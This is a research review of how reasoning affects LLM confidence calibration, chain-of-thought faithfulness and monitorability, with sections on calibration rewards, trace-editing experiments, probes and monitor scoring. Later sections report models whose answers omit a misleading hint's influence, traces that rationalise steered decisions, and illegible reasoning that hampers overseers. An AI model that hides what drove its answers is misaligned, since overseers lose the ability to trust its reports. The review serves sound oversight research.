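Three papers appear to disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated on every metric in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) varied how much two models reasoned and concluded that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) drew the same conclusion from tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

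| Study | Models | Task | Change in reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, 32B | TriviaQA (trivia) | Ordinary to reasoning model | ECE fell from 0.084 to 0.029 |
| | Same | NonambigQA (factual questions) | Same | ECE fell from 0.246 to 0.209 |
| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini | GPQA (hard science) | Low to high effort | ECE fell by 5.5%, accuracy rose by 10.8% |
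| | Same | Questions answered wrongly at every level of effort | Same | ECE rose by 2 points for Claude and 7 for o3-mini |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Experts' confidence in climate statements | 0 to 384 thinking tokens | Overestimate rose from 6% to 21.3% |
| | Same | Experts' ratings of cancer risks | 0 to 320 thinking tokens | Overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Lacombe and colleagues took statements from climate reports, hid the label that gave the experts' confidence (low, medium, high or very high), and had the model guess it. This does not test calibration as defined above, because a model can be poor at guessing what experts think and still know how often its guesses are right. Gemini did tend to choose stronger labels when it thought for longer, but its accuracy did not simply get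 worse. Accuracy was 41.7 percent without thinking, peaked at 45.0 percent with a small budget, and was 35.7 percent at 768 tokens and 41.7 percent again at the maximum of 24,576. The early gain amounts to 10 of the 300 statements.

Mei and colleagues' results are also narrower than their abstract suggests. More reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average across five benchmarks. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, where accuracy barely changed. It also got worse on the questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort.

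Looking only at wrong answers can make a well-calibrated model seem overconfident. Suppose a model gets 50 percent of questions right after brief reasoning and states 50 percent confidence in each answer. After longer reasoning, it gets 80 percent right and states 80 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated in both cases. But its confidence on the questions it still gets wrong rises from 50 to 80 percent, so ECE on that subset rises by 30 points. The SimpleQA result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that reasoning can inflate confidence.

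A lack of evidence might explain the SimpleQA results, since longer thinking can't supply a missing fact. Lacombe and colleagues favour this explanation because web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate labels from 48.7 to 89.3 percent. However, the published reports print the label right after each statement, so a search that found the statement may well have found the answer too. Yoon and colleagues also found better calibration on factual questions without any search. On NonambigQA, the reasoning version of GLM-4 had a lower ECE than the ordinary version even though its accuracy was 7 percentage points lower, so a model that lacks facts need not be overconfident.

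Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence, though this can't explain a disagreement between studies that all had models state their confidence in words. Some studies instead use the probability that the model assigns to its answer tokens. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that in models that read images and text, this probability rises along the trace at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. Later in the trace, the model has often already written its answer, which makes the answer tokens easy to predict. A study that uses this measure will therefore tend to find that reasoning causes overconfidence, regardless of what confidence the model would state if asked.

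The remaining difference is that Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while the other two papers compared more reasoning with less. When Yoon and colleagues forced longer traces by appending "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve. It seems that exploration usually helps calibration, that extra length often adds nothing, and that confidence can gradually rise on questions where more reasoning produces no more correct answers.

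Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested a small Llama model on 47 trick questions. They report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every reasoning budget, but also that its expected calibration error (ECE) was as low as 0.015. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

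### What in the trace helps

Yoon and colleagues also looked for the cause of the improvement. They cut traces off at each tenth of their length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level. In reasoning models, calibration improved fairly steadily as more of the trace was included, while in ordinary models it stayed flat or got worse.

They then edited the traces of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and had it state its confidence again. With the full trace, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.042. Deleting the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Deleting the alternatives and reversals, which left only the steps supporting the final answer, raised it to 0.161, about as high as with no trace at all (0.150). With only the supporting steps, the model has little reason to doubt its answer. Part of the increase may have occurred because the model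 would not have written the edited traces itself, but the result is still some of the best evidence that exploration itself improves calibration.

The paper's tables give identical scores for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, across all six datasets. This is probably an error, so the count of 33 out of 36 probably rests on only five models. The error matters more if the Qwen3 figures are wrong, because Qwen3 provided the only comparison between two modes of the same weights.

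Stated confidence also appears to depend partly on how the trace is worded. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", ECE rose to 0.109, although AUROC improved. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found other phrases that made models overconfident, and suppressing them improved calibration without lowering performance.

### Before and after in newer models

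In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, then had them solve it in a new call. Kale then showed each model the question with its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

| Model | Task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
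| | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| | Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| | Logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Solving the problem first improved both models' calibration in mathematics and barely changed their ECE on trivia. On the logic puzzles, it greatly improved GPT-5.4's calibration and worsened Claude's, with both changes well outside the margins of error. Task type alone therefore can't explain when reasoning causes overconfidence. The puzzles come from RiddleBench, on which QwQ-32B often accepted flawed reasoning as sound, so reading a plausible but wrong solution may have raised Claude's confidence.

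Mei and colleagues gave each model's reasoning trace to a fresh instance of the same model and asked for a new confidence estimate, without letting it change the answer. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mainly when the prompt told the model to look for flaws, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. As in the review experiments in multi-pass systems, a fresh context did not guarantee a better judgement.

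### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a fix called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$, and training subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

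A right answer with 90 percent confidence gets a reward of 0.99, a wrong one with 90 percent gets −0.81, and a wrong one with 20 percent gets −0.04. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where it is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

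A logarithmic penalty, for example, lacks this property because a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest one. If the model gives an answer that has a 50 percent chance of being right and states 50 percent confidence, it would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence, it would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model answered 63.0 percent of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that claimed near certainty on every answer would get these scores, because its ECE would equal its error rate. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1 percent, ECE was 0.03 and AUROC was 0.69. On mathematics,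 switching from ordinary reinforcement learning to RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9 to 72.7 percent.

The improvement only partly carried over to other tasks. On six datasets not used in the HotpotQA training, average ECE was 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21, still a large error, after RLCR.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Leaving out the analysis raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the number of tokens. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. In the mathematics experiment, first training the model on uncertainty analyses written with DeepSeek-R1 gave the best calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but accuracy on them was 43.8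 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for RLCR without this step.

Better confidence estimates also help a system choose among drafts. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence beat plain majority voting across seven datasets. The gain may be smaller on factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B to state the confidence that a simple classifier had estimated from its activations at the end of the trace, and ECE on unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 0.542 to 0.113. But picking the draft with the highest classifier score was barely better than voting. The classifier could identify which questions the model could answer, but was much worse at identifying which of several answers to the same question was right.

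Two papers from 2026 try to improve on RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only work with confidence values the model already produces, so it first uses fine-tuning to adjust their range.

### CALIBER

The probability that a model will solve a problem differs from the probability that a particular solution is right. Finlay and colleagues built their method, CALIBER, on this distinction. The model states one confidence before its reasoning and another after its answer. If 8 of 32 attempts at a problem succeed, training pushes the confidence before reasoning towards 0.25 in all of them. It pushes the confidence after the answer towards 1 in the 8 successful attempts and towards 0 in the other 24. Leaving out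 a term for correct formatting, the reward for attempt $i$ is

$$R_i = c_i + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{pre},i} - \hat{p})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{post},i} - c_i)^2\bigr]$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate over all attempts at the same problem. Because those attempts share the target $\hat{p}$, the reward for $p_{\text{pre}}$ varies little among them, and the other terms drowned it out in early runs. The researchers therefore trained the first confidence alone for a while before adding the rest.

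In one example, a person catches flu, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have it. The model had to find how many people each person infects per round. It stated 80 percent confidence, set up the wrong equation and found that it had no whole-number solution. It then guessed 14 (the correct answer is 13) and lowered its confidence to 30 percent.

The main test used 1,000 held-out mathematics problems. The other methods in the table are simplified versions of earlier work, all trained in the same way. The scores for CALIBER use the confidence stated after the answer.

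| Training | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| Confidence before reasoning, success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| Confidence after, this answer (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| Confidence after, success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 79.3% | 0.039 | 0.787 | 82.7% |
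| Confidence after, mixture of both | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

The paper's headline 52.5 percent reduction in ECE comes from the smaller model, where ECE fell from 0.059 to 0.028. In the larger model, ECE fell by 4.3 percent, and two rival methods rank answers slightly better. Compared with training on correctness alone, CALIBER lowers accuracy by 0.9 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.6 points at 30 billion. The researchers chose the best of several checkpoints for each method using the same 1,000 problems, so all the scores in the table are probably slightly too favorable.

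That choice doesn't affect the transfer tests, where the results are more impressive. On GPQA, CALIBER's ECE was 0.093 with the smaller model, compared with 0.127 for the best rival, and 0.025 with the larger model, compared with 0.090. CALIBER also had the lowest ECE on TriviaQA at both sizes. On SimpleQA it had the lowest ECE at the smaller size, but at the larger size its ECE was 0.399 and a rival's was 0.374. Both models were poorly calibrated on SimpleQA. They answered about 5 percent of the questions correctly, yet their average confidence in wrong answers was 34 percent for the smaller model and 44 percent for the larger.

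To check whether the pairing of confidence and target matters, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. On the mathematics problems, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER at the smaller size (0.024) and much worse at the larger (0.087). On the three other datasets, CALIBER had the lower ECE at both sizes, for example 0.111 against 0.256 on TriviaQA for the larger model. But the paper describes a swapped run with 400 warm-up steps out of 500, while the larger CALIBER model had 100. If the larger swapped model also had 400, that may explain some of the difference.

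In the larger model, confidence stated before reasoning remained a weak predictor of correctness. On the mathematics problems it averaged 0.936 for attempts that turned out right and 0.912 for those that turned out wrong. After reasoning, the averages were 0.868 and 0.646. Confidence stated before reasoning would therefore be almost no help in deciding which questions need more thought, but confidence stated afterwards would help a good deal in deciding whether to trust an answer.

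### Declining to answer

Calibrated confidence lets a system decline to answer when the risk is too high. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 75 percent sure. This rule works only if the confidence values themselves are accurate, so a good AUROC isn't enough.

Reasoning training can make models less likely to decline to answer, because a reward for correctness scores an abstention the same as a mistake, while a guess might be right. Damani and colleagues report that models were bad at recognising when not to answer on AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and others, and that reasoning training often made them worse. Xi and colleagues cite a finding that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will submit an answer much better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

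The effect of reasoning varies between models. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests whether models decline to answer questions about a video when the video doesn't contain the answer. Thinking made a Flash model decline more often, by 4 to 13 percentage points, but made a Qwen model decline less often under ordinary prompts. The study attributes the difference to how each model learned to reason.

### Whether doubts reach the answer

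A doubt in the trace needs to appear in the answer only if the model has not resolved it. In the coat example, the model was unsure which price the increase applied to, but it reread the question and resolved the doubt, so the user lost nothing when the answer left it out.

*TRAPSBench* provides direct evidence that a model's final answer can leave out doubts that appear in its reasoning. It examined about 100 confident, unsupported answers from each model. In the Qwen thinking model's sample, 24 percent of the traces contained doubt that the final answer left out, the highest share of any model tested. Someone who read only those answers would have missed the warnings. The sample includes only answers that should have been abstentions, so it can't show how often doubts do reach the user.

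But those warnings are hard to interpret. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training models to think makes them voice uncertainty more often. That uncertainty often either did not predict whether the answer was right or was more common when it was wrong. Well-calibrated statements of confidence were among the best signs of a right answer.

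Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used another model to rate how decisive each step of a reasoning trace sounded, from 0 to 1. QwQ-32B averaged 0.753 on AIME problems, where it got 87 percent right, and 0.545 on a set of expert questions, where it got 11 percent right. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average fell from 0.834 to 0.680 while accuracy fell from 63 to 6 percent. The traces sounded less certain on the harder questions, but by much less than the drop in accuracy would justify. A monitor that counts hedges would therefore need each model's usual rate of hedging as a baseline to distinguish an ordinary "maybe" from a warning.

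## Interventions that test whether the answer follows from the exploration

A doubt in the trace is a useful warning only if the trace influences the answer. To test this, researchers change the trace while keeping the model and question the same, and check whether the answer changes as the new text implies. In the coat example, a researcher could replace "A quarter of 60 is 15, which gives 75" with "A quarter of 60 is 20, which gives 80" and let the model continue. If it answers 80, the edited step determined the answer. If it points out the mistake and answers 75, it also took the step into account. If it answers 75 without comment, it may have ignored the step or silently corrected it, and the text doesn't show which.

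Other experiments cut the trace short and force an answer, give the model a different trace, or change the evidence after the model has finished reasoning. Some examine the model's internal activations as it writes, without changing the text.

### Misleading steps and altered conclusions

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) edited both the middle and the end of the trace. They tested six open models: four DeepSeek models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B, and Skywork-OR1, which is the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after further reinforcement learning. They used 198 questions from GPQA and 88 questions on global facts from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For the main results, the models continued drafts written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

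In their first test, Xiong and colleagues inserted a faulty restatement of the answer options into the model's draft. The restatement either shifted every label by one, so that A became B, or introduced a mistake into the option the draft favoured. They placed it near the beginning, middle or end of the draft and worded it as either ordinary forward reasoning or second thoughts. Another language model then judged whether the tested model had explicitly corrected the error or accepted it. They counted a response as faithful if the model corrected the error and kept its conclusion, or accepted the error and changed its conclusion to match.

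By this standard, the models were faithful in 46 to 58 percent of cases on GPQA and 49 to 68 percent on MMLU. Second thoughts usually had more effect than forward reasoning. With shifted labels on GPQA, QwQ's rate was 69 percent for second thoughts and 40 percent for forward reasoning. But a low score can also reflect sensible behaviour, because the question still contained the correct options and a model that silently ignored a bad copy of them would count as unfaithful.

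The second test altered the draft's conclusion. One version added a statement, without reasoning, that a different option was correct, and the other added an argument for that option written by GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered once immediately and once after writing its usual explanation. The table gives the results for GPQA, and its last two columns are averages over the two versions.

| Model | Faithful to inserted steps | Same answer with and without explanation | Answer matches altered conclusion, immediate | Answer matches altered conclusion, after explanation |
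|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 45.5% | 48.7% | 57.9% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 46.1% | 68.2% | 52.7% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 55.0% | 71.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 57.8% | 67.1% | 51.5% | 30.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1% | 83.8% | 19.7% | 19.4% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 55.9% | 66.8% | 38.6% | 21.3% |

In every model except QwQ, writing an explanation made the answer much less likely to match the altered conclusion. The answer stage therefore involves some reasoning and doesn't just repeat the draft's conclusion.

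Xiong and colleagues call the second column "draft reliance", but this name can be misleading. QwQ gave the same answer with and without an explanation more often than any other model, yet that answer rarely matched the altered conclusion. Because the rest of the draft still argued for the original conclusion, a model that rejects one contrary sentence at the end may be following the draft as a whole. The reasoned alternative is a fairer test. When the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote an explanation, its answers matched the reasoned alternative 43 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the bare statement.

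The models varied far more on MMLU, where answers matched the altered conclusion in 82 percent of cases for that DeepSeek model, 50 percent for Skywork-OR1 and 13 percent for QwQ. Skywork-OR1 is the same DeepSeek model with extra reinforcement learning, which probably made its answers less likely to follow the draft's stated conclusion, though this is only one pair of models.

### New evidence after an old trace

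A trace can also become wrong because the evidence changes after the model has finished reasoning. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, gave models a passage with one altered fact, such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and saved the trace each model wrote. They then restored the original passage and asked for an answer in one of two ways. In "continuation", they put the old trace in the model's thinking block, and the model answered straight after it. In a "separate call", they put the old trace in the user's message, followed by the restored passage, and turned thinking off.

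When there was a conflict on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage 24 percent of the time with continuation and 78 percent with a separate call. Across three models and two question sets, the separate call raised this rate by 30 to 61 percentage points. Deleting the trace, a common test of whether a model uses it, would not have revealed this difference, because deletion lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both arrangements.

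Part of the benefit of a separate call comes from the order of the text. When Li and colleagues put the trace after the passage in the separate call, 60 to 91 percent of the advantage disappeared for two of the models, though much less disappeared for gpt-oss-20b. Telling the model to verify its trace did not help. In HotpotQA conflicts, Qwen3-14B followed the current passage 14 percent of the time with continuation and 13 percent with an added instruction to verify the trace, compared with 60 percent with a separate call and 87 percent when it reasoned again from the new passage.

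With continuation, the models repeated the outdated conclusion in 66 to 87 percent of conflicts, whereas Xiong and colleagues' models often rejected an altered conclusion. The results probably differ because the whole trace supported the outdated conclusion here, while Xiong and colleagues changed only the ending. The traces here were also much simpler. Qwen3-14B's averaged 68 tokens, and for two Qwen3 models, the last line alone improved accuracy nearly as much as the full trace did. That is unlikely to hold for a long mathematical derivation.

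### Cutting the trace short

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut each trace at every tenth of its length and had the model answer immediately with a single letter. They tested three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 31–42 percent with no trace to 49–73 percent with the full trace, although 7 to 11 percent of questions changed from right to wrong.

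They also replaced the trace with other text of the same length, to check that its content was responsible for the gain.

| Text in the thinking block | Change in accuracy compared with no trace |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |

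These controls are a big improvement on the short row of dots in the original chain-of-thought experiments. They show that neither extra length nor the style of reasoning explains the gain. But Ballon and colleagues point out that this result doesn't make the trace a faithful account of how the model decides. The trace could contain useful information and still leave out something that influenced the answer.

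### Edited traces and ordinary ones

If editing a step in the text changes the answer, the model may only be rereading its transcript and responding to the edit. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged and replaces the network's internal values at a chosen point. Each problem was a chain of two to six lookups among invented words. For each step, the researchers prepared a version of the problem in which that step had a different result, so they knew which answer to expect if the model used that step.

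In Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the expected answer in 88.2 percent of cases and patching did so in 76.9 percent. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, falling from 20 points with two lookups to 7 points with six. In Qwen3-1.7B, the patching rate fell from 68 percent with two lookups to 30 percent with six, so the smaller model's written steps had less influence on the answer as the problems got harder.

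Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the written steps. But the gap between the text-edit and patching results may be partly due to patching. When they patched the underlying fact in the question, which the model needs to solve the problem, the answer changed as expected in only 83 percent of cases. Patching evidently misses some dependence, so the true figure for written steps may lie between the two measurements.

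Both methods are even less informative about unaltered traces. Suppose the model works out 75 euros for the coat and then confirms it by multiplying 80 by 0.9375. Deleting either calculation leaves the answer at 75, so removing one step at a time would suggest that neither matters, even if the model used both. The opposite error is also possible, because a planted mistake can mislead a model that would never have made that mistake on its own.

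The source of the draft also affects the results. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments on GPQA, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers matched the altered conclusions in 46 percent of cases when other models had written the drafts and 59 percent when it had written them itself. These figures measure how the model responds to a conflict created by altering a draft's conclusion. Ordinary drafts usually contain no such conflict, so the figures do not mean that about half of the model's ordinary answers contradict their drafts.

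### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Researchers can study unedited traces by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At successive points in each trace, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when made to answer immediately, and with the prediction of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and could reply that it was not yet possible to tell.

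On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. On GPQA, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing even though its activations already indicate the final answer with near certainty. In one example, the probe's confidence was over 90 percent before R1 had written anything, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

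The probe reads the model's activations and Gemini reads its text. The difference between how quickly the two improved along the trace was 0.417 for R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, where a value near zero means they improved at about the same rate. For gpt-oss-120b the values were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text gained information more slowly than its activations. The answer was generally readable earlier in larger DeepSeek models, probably because they could already answer more of the questions without reasoning.

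Written reversals and doubts reflected the model's uncertainty to some extent. In R1's MMLU responses, they appeared about half as often per step when the probe stayed above 90 percent confidence throughout. But they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction, so a single "wait" is weak evidence that the model is changing its answer.

*Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, adds that the term "performative" does not imply deception. It also reports that stopping R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident cut token use on MMLU by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. On GPQA, early stopping cut token use by 33 percent with no loss of accuracy. An earlier version of the paper reported an 80 percent reduction on MMLU.

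A probe that predicts a model's answer may be detecting the name the model is about to write rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model's activations must contain the information needed to write a candidate answer's name just before the model writes it. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several named candidates, just before it first mentioned a wrong one. A probe for the next name was right 97 percent of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22 percent, close to chance.

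This doesn't account for the MMLU result. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking on, a probe could predict the model's final answer well above the baseline before the text had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one 12 percent, so it wasn't just solving the questions itself. The model may still not have committed to the answer, because a probe can also detect an early leaning that later reasoning might overturn.

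Steering, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, gives more direct evidence of early decisions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether a reasoning model would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. Steering along the direction associated with that decision reversed it in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the trace then often justified the new choice. An overseer reading such a trace would see reasons that did not cause the decision.

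In other tasks the answer forms during the trace. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2026) used small arithmetic problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2. Probes recovered the value of A only 18 percent of the time before Qwen2.5-7B started reasoning, but 100 percent of the time during the reasoning. Patching activations in the written steps changed the final answer, while patching those in the question did not. These problems have several dependent steps, so the result fits the serial-computation argument. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, a probe did little better than a text-only baseline for the first three-quarters of the trace and became highly accurate only at its end.

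*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked at each reasoning step whether the model's activations favoured the correct answer and whether its text had already stated it. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 62 percent of steps, but the rate depended heavily on the task. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 91 percent on a logic benchmark and 28 percent on a planning benchmark. The measure is crude, since it counts the text as having reached the answer once the answer appears, even as a mere possibility. The paper's stronger evidence is that replacing the text of steps that barely changed the internal signal left accuracy essentially unchanged.

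### Answers that omit or tidy up the reasoning

A model's answer may omit an influence that its reasoning trace records. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a claim to have seen the answer key without permission. Young kept the 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer and searched the trace and the answer separately for keywords related to the hint.

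| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The share of responses that mentioned the hint only in the thinking ranged from 20 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 95 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. This is partly because the thinking typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, while many answers, especially in the models with the highest rates, were a single letter. The keywords also include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long trace can easily contain for other reasons. The keyword counts alone therefore can't establish Young's claim that the pattern is not a measurement artefact.

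Some of the individual cases are more persuasive. On a question about diabetic patients and catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking recognised the medical case for one option, but its answer supported the hinted option with a physiological explanation that was not in the thinking. In another case, gpt-oss-120b wrote in its trace that it would avoid stating outright that an option was false. Someone who read only these answers would be misled about why the models chose them. In the 11.8 percent of cases with no keyword in the thinking or the answer, reading the thinking might not help either.

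Reasoning and answers can also differ in legibility. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tests 14 models and finds that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then write a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Cutting traces off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53 percent, so the garbled text may help the model reach the right answer. But the cut also removes everything after it, so this test can't separate the value of the garbled text from the value of a longer trace. Illegibility increased with difficulty, which is a problem for overseers because models seem to depend most on their written reasoning when questions are hard.

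### Repairing a draft and predicting the answer

An answer stage that does its own reasoning can correct a bad draft. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models partial traces that had led weaker models to wrong answers on GPQA. Given the first 20 percent of a trace, the stronger models answered correctly 21 to 34 percent of the time when they had to answer at once, and 43 to 68 percent when they could continue reasoning. Given the first 80 percent, they answered correctly 16 to 25 percent of the time when they had to answer at once, and 25 to 50 percent when they could continue. Ballon and colleagues infer that the wrong traces contained something useful, but the stronger models may have been able to solve the questions without them.

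Each repair makes the draft a worse guide to the answer, and simple accounting shows by how much. Let $r$ be the share of questions on which the draft's conclusion is wrong and the final answer is right, and $s$ the share on which the reverse happens. If $D$ is the share on which the answer differs from the draft's conclusion, then

$$D \geq r + s \geq r - s = \text{gain in accuracy}$$

An answer stage that corrects 12 percent of answers and turns another 2 percent from right to wrong raises accuracy by 10 points, but it contradicts the draft at least 14 percent of the time. A monitor that predicts the answer from the draft's conclusion will be wrong at least that often. Its errors will probably be concentrated on questions the draft got wrong, because those are where the answer stage has the most to correct.

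How much this harms oversight depends on whether the model writes down the repair. When Qwen3-14B reasoned again from the new passage, it roughly doubled the number of tokens but produced a second trace that a monitor could read in place of the outdated one. When QwQ rejected an altered conclusion in an immediate answer, it gave no explanation, so a monitor would have seen a draft that ended with one option and an answer that gave another.

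## Monitoring tests: what can be detected from each visible stage

A monitor only needs enough evidence to recognise one kind of behaviour, such as cheating on a task or relying on a planted hint. It can still succeed when the record of how the model reached its answer is incomplete, as it is after a silent repair. Monitoring tests measure how often the monitor succeeds, and how that rate changes when it can read the trace, the actions or only the answer.

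### How a monitoring test works

Researchers first collect responses for which they know whether the behaviour occurred. They show part of each response to the monitor, usually another language model, and compare its verdicts with what they know. OpenAI's score for these tests, g-mean², is the product of two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets out:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

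A monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is how often it flags responses that show the behaviour, and its true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears responses that don't. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating responses and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0.

Multiplying the rates makes it possible to compare models that differ in how often they misbehave. In the example, F1, which combines the share of cheating found with the share of alerts that are real, is 0.84. If only 10 of the 200 responses cheat and the monitor is equally good, F1 falls to 0.43, while g-mean² is still 0.72. But an overseer would notice the change, because only 8 of the monitor's 27 alerts are now real. A good g-mean² therefore doesn't guarantee a manageable number of false alarms when the behaviour is rare.

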